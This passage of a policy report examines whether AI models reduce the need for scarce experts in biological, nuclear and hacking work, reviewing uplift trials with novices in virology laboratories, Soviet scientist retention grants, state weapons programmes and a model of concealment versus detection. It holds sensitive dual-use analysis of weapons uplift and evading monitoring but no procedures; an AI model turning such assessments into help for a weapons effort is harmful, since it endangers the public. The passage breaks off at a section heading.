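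These accounts are compatible if the people who gain most are trained scientists working just outside their own field. They lack the specific knowledge but know enough to question an answer that looks wrong. The generalists in the plant disease exercises were such scientists.

Measuring how much a model helps is also difficult. In an invented example, a model doubles a trained person's chance of success and multiplies a novice's by five.

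| Group (all numbers invented) | People with the motive | Chance of success, without and with the model | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 30% and 60% | 0.3 |
| Novices, if the task is nearly within reach | 100 | 1% and 5% | 4 |
| Novices, if the task is far out of reach | 100 | 0.01% and 0.05% | 0.04 |

The novices' uplift is fivefold in both rows, but they add more danger than the trained person in one and much less in the other. This is because the starting chance of success differs, which a written test can't measure. In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with models had no significant advantage on the hardest measure, which suggests that some of the work was still far too difficult for them in 2025.

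If models help trained people most, vetting insiders more carefully would not be enough, because most trained people aren't insiders. In the United States, more people earn biology PhDs in a single year than are approved to handle the country's listed pathogens. The exercises with Mythos 5 and 5.1 suggest that a model may let some of these unvetted biologists do a specialist's work. Personnel-based controls would then cover less of the threat, even if novices gained nothing.

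### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some people who work on biosecurity think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. They argue that skilled people will get dangerous help from a model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If developers wait until novices succeed, the warning will come too late. Past attackers may also have been skilled. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. As an insider, he already had access and did not need a chatbot's help.

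The reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so most people who want to do serious harm are probably novices. Some experts could also do such harm without a model, so a model mainly saves them time.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the trials. Trials with trained people give better early warning, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should give them the most weight. Trials with novices are better for estimating how much of the threat comes from people outside every vetted group, but only once novices can complete the work at all. Trained people who have never needed a clearance or a records check matter for both uses, and the published trials have only begun to measure how much models help them.

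Researchers also have a practical reason to prefer novices. People who know almost nothing about virology are easy to find and divide into similar groups, whereas two specialists may differ enormously. One solution is to have each specialist do one task with a model and a matched task without it, in random order, and then compare that person's two results.

To settle the dispute as far as written tests can, a trial would need to give the same tasks to novices, biology graduates, biologists with doctorates and specialists, all using the newest models. It would also need a condition in which people could question a human specialist, which none of these trials had. If people did as well with the model as with the specialist, the model would have replaced the specialist's advice for those tasks. If only people with doctorates did as well with the model, an outsider would still need to recruit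 someone with training, but could choose from many thousands of people whom no government vets.

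## Laboratory trials: whether advice becomes practical skill

Advice from a model or a specialist is useful only to someone who can carry it out, and written tests can't show whether people can. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that AI companies' usual tests miss the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. It concludes that answering the sceptics will probably take trials in which people do real laboratory work. Few such trials exist, because they are slow and expensive. The largest public one ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

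### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston and gave them a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

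The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all.

Participants worked on five harmless tasks that stood in for stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of these were core tasks, meaning that building the virus would require completing all of them. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own instructions, learn the equipment and pick supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

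The researchers also kept participants from getting human help by blocking email and messaging, and by letting them read online forums but not post on them. This is reasonably close to the situation of an outsider who can't recruit an expert, which is the situation personnel-based controls try to create. But the participants' task was easier than an outsider's in other ways, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project.

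### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had chosen this as their main measure before the trial began, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

That P value means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that the models are useless. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

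The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the specialists and forecasters surveyed beforehand also predicted success rates that were too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

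The main result is strong evidence against a very large effect, such as mid-2025 models turning most beginners into competent virologists within a summer. At the planned success rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. The result can't rule out that a model could double the number of capable outsiders, which would matter a great deal to a control that relies on there being few of them.

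### Help along the way

The individual tasks give a fuller picture, since more people completed them.

| Task | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 people. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The cell-growing result is the trial's best sign that AI helped, though the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

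The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. But it seems reasonable to conclude from the whole trial that AI probably helped a little and may not have helped at all.

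These results show little sign of small gains at separate stages multiplying into a large one, as they did in the invented seven-stage example. In the same statistical model, the ratio for completing all three core tasks was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), about the same as for one typical task.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Someone can reach a late step only by passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to lead all the way through, and the 21 steps are not separate pieces of evidence. The models seem to have been good at getting people started, which often means finding an approach and working out what is needed. The AI group fell behind only at the last step of the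 DNA task, where the product had to be right.

Participants' opinions were less favourable to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The obvious explanation for YouTube's popularity is that people learn physical skills by watching, as those who emphasize tacit knowledge would expect. YouTube may look more popular relative to AI than it was, because people in the AI group could split their praise among models from three companies. But even if the explanation is right, it offers little reassurance about personnel-based controls, because people can watch a video without recruiting anyone.

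More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells to the required standard without a teacher or an AI model. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that the task depends on skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. It also fits Jia and colleagues' estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in weeks. Skills like these were already hardly scarce, so AI could do little to make them more common.

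### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, which suggests that the advice they received often wasn't good. If so, the low success rates are weaker evidence than they first seemed for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of tacit knowledge, which predicts that novices will fail at the bench even with good advice.

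Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the DNA task. Before the bench work, participants had to decide what to combine and how, which needed only a computer. A careful reader could work out the answer from the data they had. A language model ought to be most useful on this kind of problem.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as getting past this point because they had asked for the right supplies. Many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they used those instead. The new analysis based its count on what people used in their last attempt.

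| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any supplies | 60 |
| Counted as choosing correctly in the original analysis | 56 |
| Had a workable choice after recoding | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people reached the bench with a workable choice, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded there. In the new count, only 29 people had a workable choice, so the success rate is 12 of 29 (41%). The other 27 had seemed to fail for lack of manual skill, but what they were trying could not have worked however skilful they were. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which probably caused at least some of these failures.

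In 2025, then, a human expert would still have been worth recruiting for this step, and might have needed only a few minutes to correct the participant. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If so, a current model may be able to give the correction that previously required an expert.

A repeat of the trial with current models would not necessarily find a large effect. The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues caution, because nobody knows how the other participants would have done with a workable choice. People who chose well were probably more careful or better at questioning a model, and both traits also help in the lab.

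Counting the last attempt also favours the higher figure. People who succeeded could stop, and their last attempt was by definition workable. Someone who made a workable choice, failed to carry it out in the lab and then switched to a wrong choice would count as having chosen wrongly, even though the original problem was manual skill. Wrong choices also did not all come from wrong advice, since people can misread a correct answer or leave out details the model needs.

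If all 27 had started with a workable choice, the number of additional successes would have depended on how skilled they were at laboratory work.

| Assumed success rate at the bench for the 27 | Expected successes in the AI group |
|---|---|
| 41%, the same as the other 29 | 23 of 77 (30%) |
| 21%, about half as good | 18 of 77 (23%) |
| None would have succeeded | 12 of 77 (16%) |

The internet group managed 18% on this task. Perfect advice on the choice might therefore have given the AI group a large advantage, a small one or none, and we can't tell which from the data.

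The gain for the whole workflow would have been smaller still. About 14 people in the AI group produced the harmless virus, a separate core task. Even if everyone in the group had assembled the DNA correctly, no more than those 14, or 18%, could have completed all three core tasks, unless the time saved had helped others finish. Most of the group would still have fallen short, although 18% is nearly three times the internet group's 6.6%.

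Of the 29 people who did have a workable choice, 17 still failed. So a lack of manual skill, or some other problem at the bench, stopped most of the people whom bad advice hadn't already stopped.

A month earlier, SecureBio had argued in an essay by Jia and colleagues that people overrate the tacit knowledge barrier. Mak co-wrote both pieces, so the judgement calls in the recoding deserve close scrutiny. But the main finding rests on what participants wrote in their notebooks, and the original count was clearly too generous. The trial is weaker evidence that hands-on skill is important than it first appeared, but it is not good evidence that hands-on skill is unimportant.

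### Two other sources of evidence

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller study at Los Alamos, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common, harmless procedure that took three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

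Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. The comparison is also harder to interpret because staff helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so some people without the model still had help from an expert.

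The study is more useful for its observations. In an earlier version, volunteers could talk to a model and show it video, which should suit people who need to learn by watching, but they found this distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. The model also often gave wrong directions about the equipment. With o1, the wrong directions seemed to stop, but people complained that its long answers slowed the work down. These models were from before the summer of 2025, so newer ones probably no longer make these mistakes, though people may still have trouble using the advice.

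Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that seeking statistical significance in such studies makes little sense, because people vary too much and the groups will usually be too small. They prefer to record in detail where people get stuck and what helps them continue. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial gives this approach some support, because notebooks and transcripts revealed more than the headline comparison had. But detailed observation of a few people can't show how many more outsiders a model makes capable, and it is hard to assess personnel-based controls without that number.

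The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a stronger result in less detail. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI didn't give a success rate for people without a model alongside this finding, so the finding doesn't establish uplift. Some novices might have succeeded anyway, since more than half the internet group in the Active Site trial could grow cells without a model.

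The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret. The answers may help people do better, or people who are doing well may have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues didn't find the same link in the cell-growing task, where neither the amount of text participants exchanged with models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. AISI said it aimed to release more of its results, and these might explain the difference.

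### The people nobody has tested

All these studies tested novices. As of mid-2026, no published trial seems to have tested people with scientific training doing laboratory work with and without a model. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because trained scientists already have most of the manual skills the novices lacked and may need only advice.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is weak evidence that advice isn't what limits skilled people at the bench, because most working scientists do experiments in their own specialities, where they need an adviser least. We can infer little from their experience about what happens when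 they try something new. They also have colleagues to ask, whereas someone working in secret may not.

The Active Site novice trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, which helps to explain why nobody has done the harder trial. These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in an account by one of the people who ran the novice trial. He thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding staff who can organise such a project well. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model to the comparison is fairly easy.

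Trials of experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, the tasks would have to be new enough to challenge them, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. The trials would also need closer oversight, because testing whether experts can do something dangerous may come close to doing it. Active Site has suggested PhD students as a possible next group, which would avoid some of these problems.

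Trials are also hard to fit into release schedules. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. METR's account proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker written tests of each model in between. If a trial then found more danger than the written tests had, the company could tighten its safeguards. This is sensible for models that a company runs itself, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

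Trials may also understate how much a model can help a determined person. Participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and better tools may appear months after its release. A real attacker could also spend much longer than 156 hours. But trials also overstate this help in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory, reliable supplies and no need to hide. It is hard to guess which of these errors matters more, and METR's account leaves the question open.

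### A trial that could separate advice from skill

The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with the newest models, but measuring the same outcome well would take many more people. If about 6.6% of the internet group again finished, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% probability would take roughly 250 people per group, more than three times as many as before. An easier task would need fewer people, about 130 per group to detect a rise from 50% to 65%, but success at it would be weaker evidence of the ability to complete a difficult project.

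The researchers could remove the selection effects in the reanalysis by giving a random half of each group the correct answer to the computational step and leaving the others to find it. A larger sample would not remove these effects. Because chance would decide who was given a workable choice, the difference between the halves would show how many failures came from choosing wrongly, and the failures among those given the answer would show how many came from the bench work.

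Like the written tests, these trials lacked a proper comparison with a human expert. A new trial could give some participants a specialist who answers only in writing, and others a specialist who works beside them. If both groups did equally well, written advice would be enough for that task, and a sufficiently good model could in principle replace the expert. If participants needed the specialist beside them, even a model with perfect knowledge would fall short unless it could watch and demonstrate.

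The same trial would show how much of an expert's help a model already replaces. If *I* is the success rate with the internet alone, *M* the rate with a model as well, and *E* the rate with a specialist at the bench, the share is

(*M* − *I*) / (*E* − *I*).

With invented rates of 7%, 17% and 27%, the model would provide half as much help as the specialist. An outsider would then still have a good reason to recruit someone, and authorities would still have a chance to notice. If the model provided nearly as much help as the specialist, the outsider would largely lose that reason for the tasks tested.

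Such a trial should include biology graduates as well as novices, because a model might replace very little of a specialist's help for people who have never worked in a laboratory but nearly all of it for people who have.

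## State weapons programmes and the emigration of scientists

Laboratory trials test one person working at a bench with an AI model. A government that wants a weapon has universities, engineers, money and perhaps ten years, so it depends much less on a chatbot's answers than that person does. Whether AI weakens the controls aimed at governments depends on how much those governments still need foreign experts. For nuclear weapons, governments have probably needed foreign experts less than Western officials feared in 1991.

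### Paying scientists to stay

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes for weapons of mass destruction. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when the country collapsed. Many soon lost pay or government work. Weiner's *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011) describes how the director of a leading nuclear weapons laboratory killed himself in 1996, partly out of shame, after his staff had gone five months without pay.

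Western governments thought that former Soviet weapons scientists might sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and a similar centre followed in Kyiv. The centres paid them to do civilian research and sent the money straight to their bank accounts. Around 2001 a grant paid a senior scientist $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The Arms Control Association counts five American programmes with the same broad aim, two of them at the Department of Energy.

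By the end of 2017, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, more than 76,000 scientists had received research grants worth a total of $569.4 million. That averages only about $7,500 each over more than two decades, or roughly a year's work at the 2001 rate. The National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013) puts the number of biology specialists among them at about 10,000 by 2012.

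### What the auditors found

In 2000, about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total, worked on American-funded projects at the two centres. GAO found that three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on these projects, and that the State Department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme couldn't reach their scientists.

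GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) is more critical of the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid scientists and tried to find them lasting private-sector jobs.

| What the Energy Department reported | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Support for 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians | Of 6,453 people on 97 projects, 54% had claimed no weapons experience |
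| 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs | The department had not verified the number, and 898 of the jobs were part-time |
| Targets based on 60,000 experts at risk | The department's own newer estimate was about 35,000 |

The 54% may be too high, because scientists declared their own experience and some may not have reported secret work. But 972 of the 6,453 were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. This gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that such grants could preserve weapons teams as well as stop them from emigrating.

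By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes saw little danger of scientists leaving for hostile countries. Many were more worried about losing them to the United States and Western Europe. The Energy Department agreed that the threat of mass migration had subsided, but it was still concerned about "targeted recruitment". A state that already has most of the staff it needs may want only one or two specialists, and grants for tens of thousands of people are a poorly targeted way to stop it from recruiting them.

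The audits counted people, jobs and payments, which can't show how many scientists would have left without the money.

### Asking the scientists

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber's earlier presentation of the results, describes a sample of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied.

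Among scientists with a Western grant, 12% were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, compared with 25% of those without one. (Half the sample was in each group, so the overall figure should be about 18.5%. The reported 21% probably comes from a slightly different count.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

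The gap between 12% and 25% is probably too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it is less clear that the grants caused it. Scientists who win Western grants may already have had better contacts and job prospects in the West, and so less interest in working in Iran or North Korea. It would be fairer to compare them with the 70 or so people who applied and failed, but the 25% figure combines that group with everyone who never applied.

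The survey also left out many of the people governments feared most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Among the scientists surveyed, those with a background in weapons research were as willing to go as others, so the missing scientists might have answered similarly, but that is a guess. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate the programme.

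Scientists who say they would consider a job may also never take it. If 21% of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had been willing to consider one, between 6,300 and 15,750 would have been open to an offer. They did not leave en masse, even though the grants reached only a minority of these scientists in any year. Most must have stayed for some other reason, perhaps because hostile states made few offers.

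### States that trained their own people

Carrigan finds that in states that built nuclear weapons or made significant progress towards them, the scientists and engineers almost always came from the state itself. Governments almost never recruited foreigners for any important part of the work. They sent some of their own people abroad to train, often under a civilian energy programme, and brought them home to teach others.

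South Africa is her main example. By the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but had never run a nuclear programme. It sent people to European and American laboratories, where some worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led the country's atomic energy board. Most of this training was in peaceful technology, which the South Africans then used for weapons.

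If Carrigan is right, the grants addressed the wrong risk. The United States and Russia worried so much about scientists leaving that they did little to monitor who was coming in. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already warned of "brain drain through training". They report that in 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

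Carrigan argues from selected cases, and secret hiring is the kind least likely to appear in the record. If the grants worked, that would also explain why there was no exodus. But the grants can't explain the older cases, because Britain, France and China followed the same pattern in the 1950s, long before anyone was paying Soviet scientists to stay at home.

If state weapons programmes never recruited many foreign scientists, AI models can't replace many of them. However, some governments may have avoided foreigners because they might be spies, or might go home and talk. A model running on a government's own network brings no such risk, so it could give expert advice to a programme that would never have hired a foreign expert. Controls on emigration wouldn't prevent this, because no scientist would need to emigrate.

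Models could also shorten training abroad or reduce the number of people who need it. They can probably provide much of the explanation, but a visitor to a foreign laboratory also gets to run the equipment and work in an experienced team. Models will therefore probably weaken visa checks and deemed export rules less where these controls prevent practical training than where they prevent conversation.

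### A. Q. Khan and his customers

Khan fits Carrigan's pattern, since he gained his experience in Europe and took it home to Pakistan. His case also shows why averages are a poor guide to this risk. If grants had kept 99.9% of 30,000 Soviet scientists at home, 30 would still have left, and any one of them might have been able to change the course of a foreign programme. Closer vetting by his employer and the Dutch authorities could have stopped Khan, but a grant for unemployed scientists would have been irrelevant because he had a job.

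Khan later ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, but his customers could not buy everything they needed. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had centrifuge parts and weapon drawings but no working enrichment plant. Iran's loss of centrifuges to an assembly mistake, and the little that Pakistan seems to have gained from a Chinese blueprint, also suggest that equipment and designs were not enough.

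A good model might have helped with some of this, for instance by suggesting likely causes of the Iranian failures if the answer or something close to it was in its training data. But Khan's network also supplied goods, and had people who knew where to get them. A model can help a buyer look for a supplier, but the buyer still has to persuade somebody to ship the parts. Those purchases leave traces, and Allison and Herzog note that the exposure of Khan's network led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data to find similar networks.

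### A formal model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog think AI could give an advantage to states that want to hide weapons programmes. Their worst case, in which leading systems rival whole weapon design teams, depends especially on models making tacit knowledge easier to pass on. They report no test of this, and one of the two works they cite for it is a philosophy article about what language models know. Models have improved a great deal since Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025, which makes the claim more plausible, but design is only part of a weapons programme.

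Their mathematical model covers the programme as a whole. It starts from the gap between concealment and detection, RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), and turns it into *R*, the number of secret weapons efforts that one would expect to go undetected over ten years:

*R* = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(*t*) [1 − *F*(*t*)] d*t*

Here λ(*t*) is the number of secret attempts that states begin per year, and *F*(*t*) is the chance that monitors find an attempt. In the main version,

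*F*(*t*) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × RAI(*t*))).

The 0.1 gives monitors at least a 10% chance of detecting an attempt, however good concealment becomes. Under the rest of the formula, detection falls sharply when proliferators overtake monitors, from about 98% of attempts when proliferators are ten points behind to about 12% when they are ten points ahead.

Allison and Herzog assume that λ is 0.05 attempts per year, reasoning that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret programme. *R* is then close to 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, for each year in which proliferators are ahead. The result therefore depends mostly on when *P* overtakes *D*, which depends on how fast they assume concealment tools improve.

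| Scenario | Initial doubling time of concealment tools | *P* overtakes *D* after | *R*, basic case | *R* with large early investment in detection | *R* if success tempts more states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

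An *R* of 0.40 means about a one-in-three chance of at least one undetected effort in the decade, and 1.44 means about a three-in-four chance. *R* rises to 1.44 because Allison and Herzog also assume that up to four times as many attempts begin once proliferators have a large and obvious lead. Without this assumption, *R* could never exceed 0.45, because states would begin only half an attempt per decade on average and monitors would catch at least a tenth of attempts. Allison and Herzog say they had no precedent for the numbers behind the assumption and chose them for plausibility.

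In Allison and Herzog's model, early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if AI improves slowly, but makes little difference in the basic case if concealment tools double every seven months. They would then rely more on export controls, limits on the spread of AI model files, and efforts to make states less interested in nuclear weapons.

The model is of little use for judging controls on people, because it has no term for recruiting or training experts. The programme's score, *P*, combines design software, 3D printing and expertise. Allison and Herzog cap *P* at 120 to represent the physical limits on a programme, but the monitors' score, *D*, never rises above 82 in any scenario, so the cap never keeps *P* below *D*. If the need for nuclear material held *P* at least ten points below *D*, monitors would find 98% or more of attempts, however good the design advice became. The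 main uncertainty is therefore how much of a programme greater expertise would let a state hide.

### Material, plant and testing

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) conclude that knowledge matters less than getting and processing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, which is still the fundamental difficulty. AI can't produce this material, and they don't expect AI to reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear programme by much. Their paper, which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released in January 2026, draws on interviews, a workshop and a survey of specialists.

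The specialists broadly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and expected it to help most in states that already had expertise and money. It might speed up simulations, find faults in a production process or make manufacturing more efficient. But the data a model would need to learn the hardest parts of weapon design are largely classified, and AI developers rarely work in the same teams as nuclear engineers.

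The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. Their views on what models can do are already somewhat dated, but their views on fissile material should last longer, because better advice doesn't remove the need for a plant to produce it.

Monitors can look for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and satellites can detect heat from a reactor. The international monitoring system looks for nuclear tests by combining seismic readings with measurements of sound and radioactive particles. Simulation may let a state skip some tests, and a state that accepts a crude weapon may not need to test at all, but both would still need fissile material.

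International inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991, even though it was large. Bajema and Zarka also think AI could combine with robotics and 3D printing to shrink a programme's footprint and help it avoid detection, which puts them closer to Allison and Herzog than their conclusion suggests. If that happened, the danger would come from changes in production, and a rule about whom scientists may advise would do little to prevent it.

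Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect than nuclear ones because their equipment has many civilian uses and they need no rare material comparable to plutonium. Controls on people therefore matter more in biology. If a state used an AI model instead of recruiting a foreign biologist, there would be fewer other signs of its programme. This may be the strongest reason to worry about state programmes, even though most of the historical evidence on recruitment concerns nuclear programmes.

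### What intelligence services would lose

Recruiting a foreign scientist can expose a secret programme, and the scientist may agree to become a source for another government. The speciality a recruiter asks for can also show which problem the programme has failed to solve. Training abroad leaves visa and enrolment records. Carrigan wants governments to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency more about who is training where.

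A state that asked an open-weight model on its own network would reveal less to intelligence services than one that tried to recruit a specialist. These services would lose the most information about narrow problems that one specialist could solve, the kind that lead to "targeted recruitment". But the model may not know an answer that exists only in classified files, so the state would still have a reason to look for a person.

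A state seeking weapons expertise might look for design files as well as scientists. Bajema and Zarka warn that as weapons laboratories put more design information into digital form, AI-assisted hackers could steal it. A thief once needed an expert to interpret such documents, but a model might now do part of that job. Security clearances would offer little protection against this kind of theft, because the hackers wouldn't need help from anyone who held one.

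Intelligence services would keep their other sources, including satellite images, purchases and intercepted messages, and AI already helps them search through these.

### Evidence from archives and a closed test

Historians could settle part of the dispute by listing everyone who held an important technical post in each known weapons programme, including failed ones, with their nationality and where they had trained. South Africa, Iraq and Libya all gave up their programmes, so investigators have had better access to records there than elsewhere. If foreigners solved problems that had stalled the local staff, recruitment would matter more than Carrigan thinks, even if few were recruited.

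Researchers could also test the effect of the grants better by comparing where scientists worked after narrowly winning or narrowly missing one. The science centres kept records of the proposals they funded and those they turned down. This comparison would measure whether scientists actually moved rather than whether they said they were willing to.

The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for testing whether an AI model can substitute for an experienced weapons designer. A weapons laboratory could give the same classified problems to several groups of physicists with no weapons background. Some groups would have only ordinary resources, some would also have a model on an isolated network, and others would also have a retired designer to question. Other designers would mark the work without knowing which group it came from, and the laboratory would publish only the overall scores. If the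 groups with the model did as well as those with the retired designer, a state would have much less reason to recruit a designer for that kind of work.

Intelligence services may be able to observe the outcome more directly by checking whether states with good AI models of their own still seek foreign specialists.

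## Hacking and weapons software: where models already do experts' work

Almost all the work of breaking into computer networks happens on a computer, so an AI model can do it rather than just advise on it. Much of the work on a modern guided weapon is also software. A nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, needs fissile material, and a biological one needs skilled laboratory work. If AI models weaken controls that depend on scarce expertise in any field, the effect should appear first in hacking and weapons software.

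### Limits on former intelligence staff

Most people who can hack learned how without needing a security clearance. One American personnel control covers former intelligence staff, a much smaller and vetted group, and limits whom they may work for. The U.S. Code permanently bars anyone who held a designated sensitive post in an intelligence agency from doing security-related work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. They must wait 30 months before doing such work for any other foreign government. Agencies can waive these limits for up to five years at a time. Former staff must also report such jobs when they accept them and at least once a year afterwards. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to five years.

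The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says the limits are a response to foreign governments gaining the experience and expertise of former US intelligence staff. The best-known case, made public in September 2021, involved three Americans who had worked in intelligence or the armed forces. According to Lawfare, they began as contractors serving the United Arab Emirates through an American company and stayed on after an Emirati company took over the project. They used skills learned in US service to help Emirati intelligence get into people's phones.

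Prosecutors charged the hacking as a breach of the arms export rules, which the Justice Department had never done before. The three men avoided a trial under the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. They agreed to pay $1.685 million between them, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, and accepted a lifetime ban on security clearances, according to George Mason University. Lawfare called such agreements "extraordinarily lenient". Former staff had been required to report some foreign jobs since 2014, and Congress added the present limits in 2022.

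The Emirates had to hire people because few had the skill it wanted. If a model could supply that skill, a government in the same position would have less reason to hire, and the limits would prevent less. But agencies choose which posts to cover based on access to sensitive sources and methods, not hacking ability. A foreign government can't use a model to learn what a former officer knows about American operations, so the law would still protect those secrets even if the skill became common.

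### Campaigns that used to need a team

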